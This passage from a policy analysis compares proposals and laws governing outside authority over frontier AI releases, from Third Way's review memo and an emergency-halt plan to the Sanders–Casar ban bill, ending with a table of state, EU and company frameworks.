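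Sexton wants either CAISI or a licensed verifier to ask "Is this model safe to release?" before every release, and to block any model that fails. Sexton denies that the aim is to give the government a standing veto, and thinks it already has one. But a reviewer who can refuse a release on such an open-ended question holds a veto by the definition used here, unless lawmakers replace the question with fixed criteria. Sexton's best argument is that the alternative is the improvised system behind the Fable order, in which one phone call could count for more than months of testing. Sexton would make refusals temporary and reversible where possible, and raise CAISI's funding from $15 million a year to at least $100 million. The memo sets no deadline for the review, so an underfunded reviewer could hold up a model indefinitely.

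Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has the most detailed plan for an emergency halt. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that the government set minimum standards for every developer's framework and have its own examiners test models and inspect companies. Changes to the standards could never reduce the margin of safety. The group argues that a company that defines safety for itself has no real standard to meet.

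If a danger emerged that the standards didn't yet cover, named senior officials could halt development, internal use or release immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would also lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period, so delays in court would favour the developer.

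Under the plan's ordinary rule, by contrast, when people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should stop further development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. In the invented case, this could delay the launch without an emergency order, because the experts disagree about the danger and would probably disagree about the safeguards too. But the plan would need to specify whose objection counts as a dispute, or a single dissenting expert could delay any model. The whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which limits the damage from a bad design but also lets developers wait for it to expire.

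The most restrictive bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's November article on the bill, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. If the danger begins when a company builds a system, every other arrangement described here, including a test before release, comes too late. The drawback of a ban is that officials would have to recognise a forbidden trait in an unfinished system. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

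### The case for no outside authority before release

Some of the best arguments against requiring approval before release come from people who support the requirement. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and that a technology's effects can be hard to foresee until it is widespread. In the same essay he complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and worries that AI will overwhelm the agencies responsible. Sexton points to the sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. A frontier model may be out of date within months, so even a much faster regulator could deprive the public of most of the model's benefits.

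A release also produces evidence that no test beforehand can match. For example, weeks of uneventful public use reassured METR about Claude Opus 4.6. The security professionals who asked for Mythos back in June argued that early access also helps defenders. Whoever controls approval can also abuse it, as some suspected in the Fable case. Axios also reports a fear that regulation will entrench the biggest developers, which already have the lawyers and technical staff to handle certification.

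On this view, a better law would require disclosure, make developers pay for the harm they cause and let officials withdraw a model once they have evidence against it. Such a law would work well against most dangers from models that a company hosts itself. The EU's system comes close, except on liability.

The argument against a general approval system fails for harm that recalls and lawsuits cannot reverse, because evidence from releasing a model is useful only if the first mistake is survivable. This supports checking models before release for a few dangers, such as biological weapons, but the case against a general system still largely holds.

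Even without a new law, outside authority would remain in the United States. The Commerce Department would keep the export-control powers it used against Fable, and it could use them without a published standard or guaranteed appeal. Someone who distrusts government power over AI therefore has a reason to support a statute that defines and limits that power.

### The texts compared

The table places each text by what it would let an outsider do about a release.

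| Text and status in December 2026 | Form of authority | Who decides, and what triggers outside power | If the outsider is silent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: in force | Notification | The developer decides. A release, an incident or a quarterly summary triggers notice. | Release goes ahead | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act: from 1 January 2027 | Notification | The developer decides, with similar triggers for notice. | Release goes ahead | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
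| Illinois's SB 315: filing from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 | Notification, plus consultation through the audit | The developer decides. The audit is annual. | Release goes ahead | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act: Commission's powers in force since 2 August 2026 | Binding veto after release | The Commission decides, after a breach or evidence of serious risk. | Model stays on the market | Up to 3% of global turnover |
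| EU code of practice: in use, voluntary | Notification | The developer decides. Putting a model on the market triggers a report. | Release goes ahead | None for declining to sign |
| OpenAI's blueprint: proposal | Comply or explain | The developer decides, after a compulsory CAISI evaluation. | Release goes ahead after the deadline | "Enforceable consequences", with no amount |
| Anthropic's framework: proposal | Between conditional sign-off and binding veto, mostly after release | An agency or court decides, after one of four violations. | A missing evaluation counts as a violation | Fines scaled to revenue, or a ban on further releases |
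| Hassabis's standards body: proposal | Consultation, perhaps conditional sign-off later | The developer decides at first. The body might decide later. | Release goes ahead while reviews are voluntary | None at first, then loss of market access |
| Altman's forum: proposal | Conditional sign-off over access | The forum decides whether members follow its rules. | Unclear | Loss of access to models or markets |
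| Hawley–Blumenthal bill: not law | Notification through compulsory testing | The developer decides, once it has taken part. | Release goes ahead if the developer has cooperated | At least $1 million a day |
| Great American AI Act: discussion draft | Review by licensed verifiers | The developer decides on release. | Release goes ahead | Unsettled in the draft stage |
| FRONTIER Act: introduced, not law | Binding veto in an emergency | The commerce secretary decides, after a verifier reports imminent catastrophic risk. | Release goes ahead | Suspension or restriction of the model |
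| Third Way's memo: proposal | Binding veto | CAISI or a licensed verifier decides on each frontier release. | Model waits, with no deadline | Model cannot be released |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan: proposal | Conditional sign-off on disputed safeguards, and a binding veto in an emergency | Examiners apply federal standards. Senior officials can order a halt, subject to a court. | A disputed safeguard means a halt, but an emergency order lapses | Penalties set by statute |
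| Sanders–Casar bill: not law | Ban on development | Congress decides in advance, by listing forbidden traits. | Ban still applies | System cannot be built |
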